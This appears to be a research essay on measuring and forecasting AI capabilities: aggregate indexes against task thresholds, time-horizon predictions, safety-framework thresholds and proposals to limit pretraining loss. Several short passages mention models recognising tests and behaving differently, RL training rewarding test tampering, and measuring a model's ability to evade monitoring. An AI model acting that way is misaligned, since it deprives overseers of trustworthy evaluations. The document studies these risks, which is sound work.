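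The change from short to long tasks may have distorted the earlier part of the trend, but it does not convincingly explain a speed-up in late 2024. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 already had an average score of 36% in March 2023, so the best models had passed 25% at least 19 months before the speed-up.

Researchers could best test whether the speed-up comes from a changing mix of benchmarks by running the models of 2023 and 2026 on one fixed set of questions, with the same set-up. The set would need some questions that the 2023 models could sometimes answer and others that the 2026 models still often get wrong. If the changing mix caused the speed-up, it should largely disappear on this set. Researchers could also recalculate the ECI so that each subject has the same total weight in every year, and check whether the speed-up remains when they use different S-shaped curves.

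Tests outside mathematics and programming would help show how general the speed-up was. Epoch AI says its evidence comes mostly from those two fields, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Most of what both sides have found is consistent with a real speed-up in mathematics and coding and little change elsewhere.

The claim that reasoning models moved ahead is safer than any figure for how much faster they improved. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, has an ECI of 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's comparison, from February 2025, has 137.6. Their 90% intervals don't overlap, and stretching the scale couldn't reverse their order. Changing the mix of benchmarks could, but only if the new mix favored reasoning very heavily. The claim that progress nearly doubled in speed is meaningful only if the ECI is an interval scale,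 which nobody has shown.

### Whether thresholds avoid the problem

Task thresholds require only an ordinal scale, which ranks models without measuring how much capability separates them. If people can use a model for a task once it scores above 80, they can use model A, which scores 90, but not model B, which scores 66. This stays true if we convert the percentages to log-odds or count wrong answers instead.

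Thresholds don't show how close a model is to passing. Models that score 20% and 79% both fail an 80% threshold, so they look the same in a record of passes and failures. Saying that the second model is close to passing means using a scale again, and whether it is close depends on which scale is used.

Suppose the best model's score on a task rises from 50% to 80% in a year, and a user needs 95%. If the score keeps rising by 30 points a year, it will reach 95% in six months. If the log-odds of success keep rising at the same yearly rate instead, it will take more than 13 months. The user's threshold is equally clear on either scale, but it gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

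Counting thresholds has the same problem with weights. A model that has crossed 30 of 50 thresholds is ahead of one that has crossed 25 only if the thresholds matter equally, or if the first model has crossed all the ones that the second has. Choosing ten thresholds for coding and two for translation makes coding count five times as much, just as including five times as many coding questions would in an ordinary benchmark.

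## Whether aggregate scores predict when particular tasks become possible

Someone who needs a model to reach 95% on a task wants to know when that will happen. If an aggregate score could predict this for every task, people who care about thresholds would want the aggregate too, and most of the disagreement would disappear. Gwern argued in 2021 that a smooth curve couldn't predict this. Researchers have since tried to make such predictions, and their results depend heavily on what they were predicting.

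### Predicting averages from computing power

Average scores over many tasks are the easiest to predict. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, with training compute spanning five orders of magnitude. It estimated each model's loss from its parameter count and amount of training text, then fitted an S-shaped curve linking loss to benchmark scores. To test the method, it fitted the curve without the lowest-loss models and compared the predicted scores for those models with their real ones.

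Predictions of average scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU one order of magnitude ahead were wrong by six percentage points on average. Single tasks were harder to predict. Epoch AI predicted over half of the BIG-bench tasks with an error below 10%, but missed some by much more, particularly those graded as multiple choice. These single-task predictions still beat guessing and a simple baseline.

Large prediction errors are to be expected on tasks that improve quickly. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the average score rose 25 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, so a six-point error in the average was equivalent to misjudging computing power by a factor of about 1.7. Each task's score rose from 0 to 100 over roughly a threefold increase in computing power, so the same misjudgment in the middle of that rise would make the prediction for the task wrong by nearly 50 points.

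Even for an average, a small error in the predicted score can mean a large error in the predicted date. Epoch AI predicted that the BIG-bench average would pass the human level of 80% at about 6 × 10²⁵ training operations, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶. The second figure is about eight times the first, so if the computing power of the largest training runs doubled every nine months, they would take more than two years to get from one to the other.

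### Predicting single tasks from the size of the training run

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a close link between loss and performance. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) formed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. A developer can extend such a line from small models to predict how large ones will score. On the other tasks, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, were too noisy to be useful, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

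The pattern on a task could also change with the set-up. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, and three of them showed clearly different trends there. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first study but rose cleanly in the second, which used more answer options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama collection looked better than models trained on the C4 collection when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

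A team at Apple was more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from computing power, using the formula

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

where *Q* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A* and α are numbers fitted to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

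Suppose α is such that a tenfold increase in computing power halves −log *Q*. Each tenfold increase then changes the accuracy to the square root of its previous value. A model that starts at 1% goes to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The formula can therefore describe a slow start, a steep middle and a gradual approach to 100%.

Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. Methods that first predicted the loss and then converted it to accuracy had errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. A more flexible formula fitted the smaller runs slightly better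 than the simple one but predicted the larger runs slightly less accurately.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues looked for straight lines, so they counted a steep S-shaped rise as irregular, while Krajewski and colleagues used an S-shaped formula. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the training recipe and the mix of data fixed. When they trained only on web text, the models scored more than ten points above chance on just eight of the 12 benchmarks and did no better than guessing on code and mathematics.

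The most important difference is that the Apple team fitted its formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, which removed the flat early stretch that makes some tasks hard to predict. Krajewski and colleagues propose that performance becomes predictable once training passes a scale that differs by task. Their proposal fits both sets of results, but it is much more useful to a developer planning a larger version of its own model than to an outsider who wants to know when any model will first do something new.

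### Predicting hard tasks from easier ones

Outsiders usually don't know how much computing power a company used to train a model, but they can see the model's benchmark scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used those scores to predict results on harder tasks. Three principal components captured about 97% of the variance in the scores of 77 models on eight common benchmarks. The first, a general component, captured nearly 80%. The second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming.

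Within each family of models, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. The same amount of computing power produced different levels of capability in different families, so computing power alone is a poor guide for comparing models from different developers.

Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the three components to performance on each harder task, using only the weaker models, and predicted the stronger models' results. They included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points, calculated from the errors Ruan and colleagues report.

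| Task | Predicting from computing power | Predicting from benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well. This is good evidence that ordinary benchmark scores can help predict when apparently sudden abilities will appear, since the researchers couldn't have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet.

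The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. The predictions were typically within about 1.5 points on AgentBench and off by about six points on AgentBoard. But the AgentBench test had only two held-out models, and the AgentBoard test had one.

These results only partly support aggregates, because Ruan and colleagues used three components and weighted them differently for each task. Programming scores mattered most for the agent tasks, for example, so a general average would have discarded useful information. The method also estimates only what a model with certain scores will be able to do, so predicting when a task will become possible requires a separate forecast of when a model will reach those scores.

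### Forecasts for agents and what happened

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark at a given time. The simplest fitted an S-shaped curve to scores and release dates. Others first predicted an aggregate score from the date, then used it to predict the benchmark score.

In tests on past data, forecasts based on the date alone had a typical error of 12.5 points. The error was 8.2 points when the forecasts used the first principal component as an intermediate step, and 9.5 when they instead used a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Using an aggregate therefore reduced the error by up to about a third, though some of the forecasts were for only two months ahead.

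Pimpale and colleagues chose the Chatbot Arena method for their real forecasts because nearly all leading models had a rating. They predicted scores for January 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of problems in real software for models to fix; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches the performance of human experts.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best results at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey about a year earlier.

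| Benchmark | Forecast from Chatbot Arena ratings | Median survey forecast | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The statistical forecast was six points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Its largest error was on RE-Bench, although the actual result covers only five of that benchmark's seven tasks. Survey respondents were about as accurate as the statistical forecast on the first two benchmarks and much more accurate on the third. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method did not account for models that reason at length before answering.

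They also predicted when models would cross particular thresholds:

- **90% on SWE-Bench Verified:** They expected this around March 2026. A comment under *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online discussion, gives the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as 93.9% in April 2026.
- **90% on Cybench:** They expected this in December 2026. The same Anthropic model solved every challenge it attempted in April, according to a summary of its test results, *Claude Mythos Preview*.
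- **Expert level on RE-Bench:** They expected this around December 2026, but models had reached it by the end of 2025.

One predicted date was about a month off, and the other two were eight months and at least a year too late. All three events fell within their 95% intervals, but the interval for RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for most planning.

The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was the most accurate, but scores passed the threshold abruptly. The best score rose 13 points in two months, from the 80.8% Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in February 2026. The commenter who reported the new score had thought flaws in the benchmark might make such a result impossible.

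A forecast also has to specify the software that runs the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks with the simple software that Pimpale and colleagues used and 62.2% with the best public software. They expected models using simple software to reach 90% in January 2028, almost two years later than models using the best software. Epoch AI's page for its *SWE-bench Verified* tests reports that upgrading the software and limits in February 2026 significantly raised scores. A forecast can therefore appear to come true early because testers changed the set-up.

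Predicting benchmark scores isn't enough to predict how useful the models will be. Survey respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Good forecasters can also mispredict the benchmarks themselves. Cotra came third in the survey, but within weeks of making new predictions in January 2026, wrote that the ones for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

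### From an index to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is closer to what an employer wants to know than a benchmark percentage is. If a capability index could predict it, the index would indicate how long a job a model can handle. Ho and colleagues tested this by matching their index, the forerunner of the ECI, with METR's results. Their best-fitting formula was

time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

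with *C* as a model's capability and the horizon in minutes. For the original GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, the formula gives about 4 minutes. For GPT-5, at 2.65, it gives about three hours. Both are close to METR's measurements, though Ho and colleagues may have used these models to fit the formula. Each increase of about 0.19 in capability doubles the predicted horizon.

To check the formula, they fitted it to a random 60% of the models and predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.85. When they did the same with single benchmarks, the median R² was 0.62.

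These R² values are for the logarithm of the time horizon, so they reflect errors by a factor, not by a number of hours. Suppose models' horizons typically differ from the average by a factor of ten. Predictions will then typically be off by a factor of about 2.4 with an R² of 0.85, and about 4.1 with an R² of 0.62. The index is clearly better, but when it predicts two hours, the actual horizon could easily be 50 minutes or five hours.

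The comparison with single benchmarks is also less fair than it looks. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, so the researchers had to leave them out. Six of the remaining 18 had a higher R² than the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but these six had at most 13 models each, about half as many as the index, and a high R² is much easier to get with so few models. SWE-Bench Verified had a negative R², which means it predicted horizons less accurately than simply using the average for every model would.

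More seriously, the index and the time horizon both rose steadily over the years, which inflates the correlation between them, as it does between benchmarks. Choosing the test models at random doesn't fix this, because most of them will fall between models of known horizon. A harder test would fit the formula to older models and predict newer ones, or check whether the index correctly ranks models released in the same month by horizon. The ten best models in the index were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so small errors could easily change their order.

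Ho and colleagues tested how well the index itself could be extrapolated. A straight line through the scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the scores of the next year's models. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models were just arriving.

### The test with Anthropic's index

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview made a real forecast possible by including a graph of the company's internal version of the ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blog post by a statistical consultant, took the values from the graph and fitted them to METR's time horizons. The fit for 50% horizons had an R² above 0.99. The post predicted that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours.

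Other people made their own predictions for the same model:

- Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used a different aggregate of benchmark scores. The formula had an R² of 0.977 on 14 reasoning models.
- The commenter who reported the SWE-Bench Verified score converted that single score into a time horizon.
- *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the rise in Anthropic's index since Claude Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings and applied them to that model's 12-hour horizon.

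| Basis of the prediction | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue's aggregate | 16 hours | not given |
| SWE-Bench Verified score | 34.4 hours | 11 hours |
| Anthropic's index, fitted to METR's results | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Anthropic's index, converted to doublings | 87 hours | not given |

The highest prediction for the 50% horizon is more than five times the lowest. Even the predictions from the two formulas with an R² of about 0.98 or more differ by a factor of 2.5. A close fit to known models is therefore weak evidence that a formula will be accurate for a much more capable model.

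On May 8, METR added a result for an early version of Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was above 16 hours. METR considers measurements in that range unreliable. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. The result therefore couldn't show which of the higher predictions was closest.

METR could measure the 80% horizon, which was 3 hours and 6 minutes, well below the predicted 5.5 hours. However, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up on the same blog, points out that METR had tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic's index score was for the version announced in April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. The low result could therefore mean either that the formula failed or that the earlier version was weaker.

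The prediction also changed when Anthropic recalculated its index in the release of Claude Opus 4.8, using 11 evaluations instead of 25. Refitting the formula to the new values lowered the estimates for Mythos Preview to 33.8 hours and 4.6 hours, although the model itself had not changed.

### Before the first success

All of these methods work best on tasks that models can already do some of the time. Epoch AI found that it could predict a benchmark only after models had made some progress on it, because results at the bottom of the curve contain little information about when scores will start to rise steeply. Ruan and colleagues also needed some models that scored above chance, though slightly above was enough.

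Suppose a model gets zero on a test with 50 questions. Its true success rate might be 0.1% or even 5%, since a model with a 5% success rate would still score zero about 8% of the time. If accuracy follows the square-root pattern in the earlier example, a model at 5% will pass 40% after two tenfold increases in computing power, while a model at 0.1% will need three. With computing power doubling every nine months, the third increase would take about two and a half years. A forecaster who has seen only zeros also can't tell whether the square-root pattern applies.

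Testers can reduce this uncertainty by making more attempts. A model with a 0.1% success rate will succeed about five times in 5,000 tries. Running that many tries is practical for short questions that a computer can mark, but much less so for a week-long project that an expert has to judge. The best agent's 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 came from six successes in 240 projects, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

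Partial credit can reveal progress before the first full success, as the steadily improving rankings on the Remote Labor Index did. But to predict from those rankings when clients will accept an agent's work, a forecaster needs to know how much better the agent must become. The best way to learn that is to see some accepted projects.

Capability indexes have the same problem with new benchmarks on which hardly any model succeeds. If Ho and colleagues are right that their method overestimates how hard such benchmarks are, forecasts based on their index will tend to predict the first successes later than they happen.

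## Thresholds and aggregate measures in AI safety decisions

A forecast that comes a year late may cost an employer some savings, but a hospital needs protection before any model can break into its network. AI developers therefore try to decide in advance which test results should make them add safeguards or hold a model back. They have mostly based these decisions on particular tasks.

### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

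A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers use these frameworks to identify in advance capabilities whose risks would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers also set out when they will test for these capabilities and how the results will affect development and release.

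OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. GPT-6 Astra did well enough in early tests before its release that OpenAI could not rule out Critical.

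To rule out a capability, a developer needs a test that the model fails. A model that can't break into a weakly defended network almost certainly can't break into a strongly defended one. If the model can break into the weakly defended network, the developer needs a harder test. Developers therefore lose evidence that their models are safe when the models saturate a safety test.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra. In tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would still have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk and has expanded its monitoring of those accounts, which should make repeated attempts harder.

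Specific tasks suit AI safety decisions better than an overall score because they more closely resemble the harmful activity. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, novices attempt a series of steps from an attack, some with access to a model and some without. If 4 out of 50 succeed without the model and 20 out of 50 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate from 8% to 40%, which is direct evidence of how much it would help an attacker. A specific task also indicates which safeguards to add. A rise from 155 to 160 on a capability index gives a developer no reason to restrict questions about biological viruses rather than questions about hacking.

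But someone still has to judge whether a model has met the definition. A company can't test Astra by letting it attack real power stations, so it needs a substitute that is realistic enough to count as a well-defended target.

### From no successes to success in every finished run

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a substitute of this kind, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected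 the network to hold for much longer.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes out of 12 are hard to explain as luck, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would do that well less than 5% of the time.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards were also off when it failed, so their absence can't explain the difference between the models.

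AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results are good evidence for the part of the definition about attacking a well-defended target, but weaker evidence for the part about finding flaws in many real-world systems, because Zero Energy is one simulated network.

A pass/fail threshold also hides progress below and above it. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so an attacker would much prefer GPT-6.2 Astra.

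A security company's graded tests also show a less abrupt change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These are the success rates on real software and hardware from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Testing only on the Elite challenges would have shown no progress, while testing only on Zero Energy would have shown models going from useless to completely reliable. The older model's scores also barely differ between Easy and Hard, so Irregular's difficulty labels may not match how hard the challenges are for models.

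### Whether general measures jumped too

Epoch AI's September 2026 figures for its capability index, the ECI, do not include GPT-6 Astra, but an earlier AISI network allows a comparison. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

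The highest ECI rose 6.3 points, from 156.2 in early February to 162.5 in early June, according to Epoch AI. At the usual rate for reasoning models, 14 points a year, it would have risen about 4.8 points. The 1.5-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in each score. Someone watching the ECI could not have told from it that models had learned to take over a company network.

Anthropic's internal index showed a clearer jump. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online reference page, this index applies Epoch AI's method to a mixture of public and internal benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models rose about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line, which put it roughly five months ahead. The result was unusual, but Anthropic could not have told from the index alone whether the gain was in hacking, biology or accounting.

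A trend restricted to hacking was more informative but still gave too little warning. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Newer models then exceeded its projections again, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

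OpenAI's pretraining loss changed more sharply than the ECI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. People outside OpenAI couldn't have used this as a warning because the company didn't publish the figures until November.

### The proposal for common limits on loss

OpenAI published them as part of a debate about "pacing" AI development. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines pacing as choosing how fast development proceeds, and slowing it when faster progress would overwhelm the institutions that have to cope with it. Pacing differs from a pause, which stops progress and later resumes it. Leicht complains that nobody has settled how pacing would work. A rule for slowing down needs a measure of how far AI has advanced, and Pachocki suggested pretraining loss.

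Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Pachocki expects this method to become less reliable, and suggests that having a replacement for it could be one condition for crossing the first limit.

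overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the past losses Pachocki gives as a guide, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate since February, but nearly three years at the earlier rate.

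If these losses use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, as a geometric average. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%, and 0.69 to 50%. An average probability of 50% doesn't indicate what a model will be able to do. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about OpenAI's graph in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

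Pachocki accepts this. He writes that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". This uncertainty is his best argument for a limit based on loss. A safety framework can require safeguards only for dangers its authors have thought of. A limit on general progress can also apply to unforeseen dangers, if its measure tracks general progress.

Different companies' losses are hard to compare, partly because their software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If another splits it into 1,300, its loss is 0.54, and its model appears to be far past the limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than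 OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this difference, but the companies would still need to use the same text, since each now measures loss on its own code.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a limit is that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning later in training.

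oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the approximate losses and Anthropic's index scores for four OpenAI models that illustrate this:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the pace of Anthropic's earlier models. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

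These examples show that a limit on loss alone could stop the wrong model, but not that loss is uninformative. They all come from a period when OpenAI made most of its progress after pretraining. More recently, loss and index scores have sometimes improved together. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts include an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a much lower loss and a clearly higher index score than the company's best public model.

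Kaplan also argues that developers could get around the limit by making a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but a small change could be enough to get around the limit. If a model assigned a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to the correct token once in every thousand tokens, a loss of 0.68 would rise to about 0.73. Larsen and colleagues want auditors who can read the training code and data, and who can train a suspicious model further to see whether it has hidden abilities.

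Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for succeeding. It has evidence that flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A flawed environment might reward a model for tampering with a test instead of fixing the program.

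The extra reinforcement learning could also defeat the purpose of the limit. Larsen and colleagues, who work on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which might then build smarter models despite the limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, so progress could catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted or a company broke it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a similar concern from Anthropic.

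Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the limit, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it. They think an incomplete limit still gains time, and that developers could add rules for later training once they agree on the first one. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer with this argument. If the limit moves work into a more dangerous kind of training, it could do harm before anyone adds the missing rules.

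### Several measures in place of one

A few days before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred to test capabilities but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan proposed tracking three other things alongside it:

- the model's overall capability after all its training
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

The list combines both approaches. Measuring overall capability requires an aggregate such as Anthropic's index, while developers could set a threshold for evading monitoring, which is a specific dangerous skill. The speed of AI research is a result of using models, but it also depends on computing power and staff. Kaplan thinks these measures could work with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers should wait for a time after training a new model before building stronger AI with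 internal models that could advance the frontier.

An index would catch o3, but developers could manipulate a limit based on one. They normally want high scores, but if a high score meant they had to stop, they would have a reason to give the model poor tools, leave out the benchmarks it does best on or do less to bring out its abilities. The score can also change without any change to the model, as Mythos Preview's did when Anthropic recalculated its index. A limit of, say, 170 would therefore need a fixed set of benchmarks and a tester other than the developer.

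Computing power is easier to measure than capability but would be a poor substitute for it. 凤凰网科技 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a limit at that level would have missed them.

### Late warnings and missed dangers

An average can hide a dangerous new skill. If one of 40 equally weighted benchmarks tests hacking, and the score on it rises from 0% to 100% while the others stay the same, the average rises by only 2.5 points. The 2026 results were less extreme because models were improving at many things. According to The Decoder, AISI sees improvements in hacking as increasingly a by-product of general gains in areas such as programming and working independently. The ECI rose too, but it would have risen about as much if models had improved at everything except hacking.

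Zero Energy had the opposite problem. Its result was specific, but testers could not tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that the next models would always succeed. They can get earlier warning by counting completed steps, as AISI did on its previous network. Even if a model never finishes, its successors may well do so soon if it completes 22 of 32 steps on average.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Pachocki expects them to recognize tests more often. This could make a dangerous model appear to fall below a threshold and could also lower index scores. Pretraining loss is probably less vulnerable, because testers calculate it from predictions of ordinary text before the model has learned to carry out tasks.

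### Using both

A national institute or an industry body could use aggregate measures to decide when to test and task thresholds to decide what to require in response to the results. For example, it could repeat all its dangerous-capability tests whenever a developer's best model had gained five points on an index or had its loss fall by 0.02 since the last full round. The difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would not have triggered new tests, but the 22-point difference on Anthropic's index would have. GPT-4.5 would have triggered them on either measure.

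Aggregates are safer as triggers for testing than as limits on development. If an index overstates a model's progress, the institute runs an unnecessary round of tests. A limit based on the same index might hold back a harmless model if the index overstated progress, or let a dangerous one through if it understated progress. The institute would still want to test at regular intervals in case a model gained a dangerous skill without a change in either aggregate.

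Trends can also help the institute prepare tests in time. Zero Energy took five months to build. If AISI's February estimate of the trend held, the length of hacking task that models can complete would slightly more than double in that time. The institute could spend five months without a test that can rule anything out if it waits for models to beat its hardest network before starting on the next one.

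Safeguards take time to build, so the threshold for starting work on them should be lower than the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose an attack would take an expert 20 hours, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and the safeguards take three months to build. The developer would have to start when models could complete tasks of about 13 hours. If progress then turned out to be faster than the trend, as it did in AISI's tests, the safeguards would be finished too late, so the developer would need to set the threshold somewhat lower.

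Untested dangers are harder to plan for. If an index jumps while the results of every dangerous-capability test stay the same, the model must have become better at something those tests don't measure. The institute could then give outside experts access to the model and ask them to look for unlisted dangerous abilities before the developer releases it or uses it to help build the next one.
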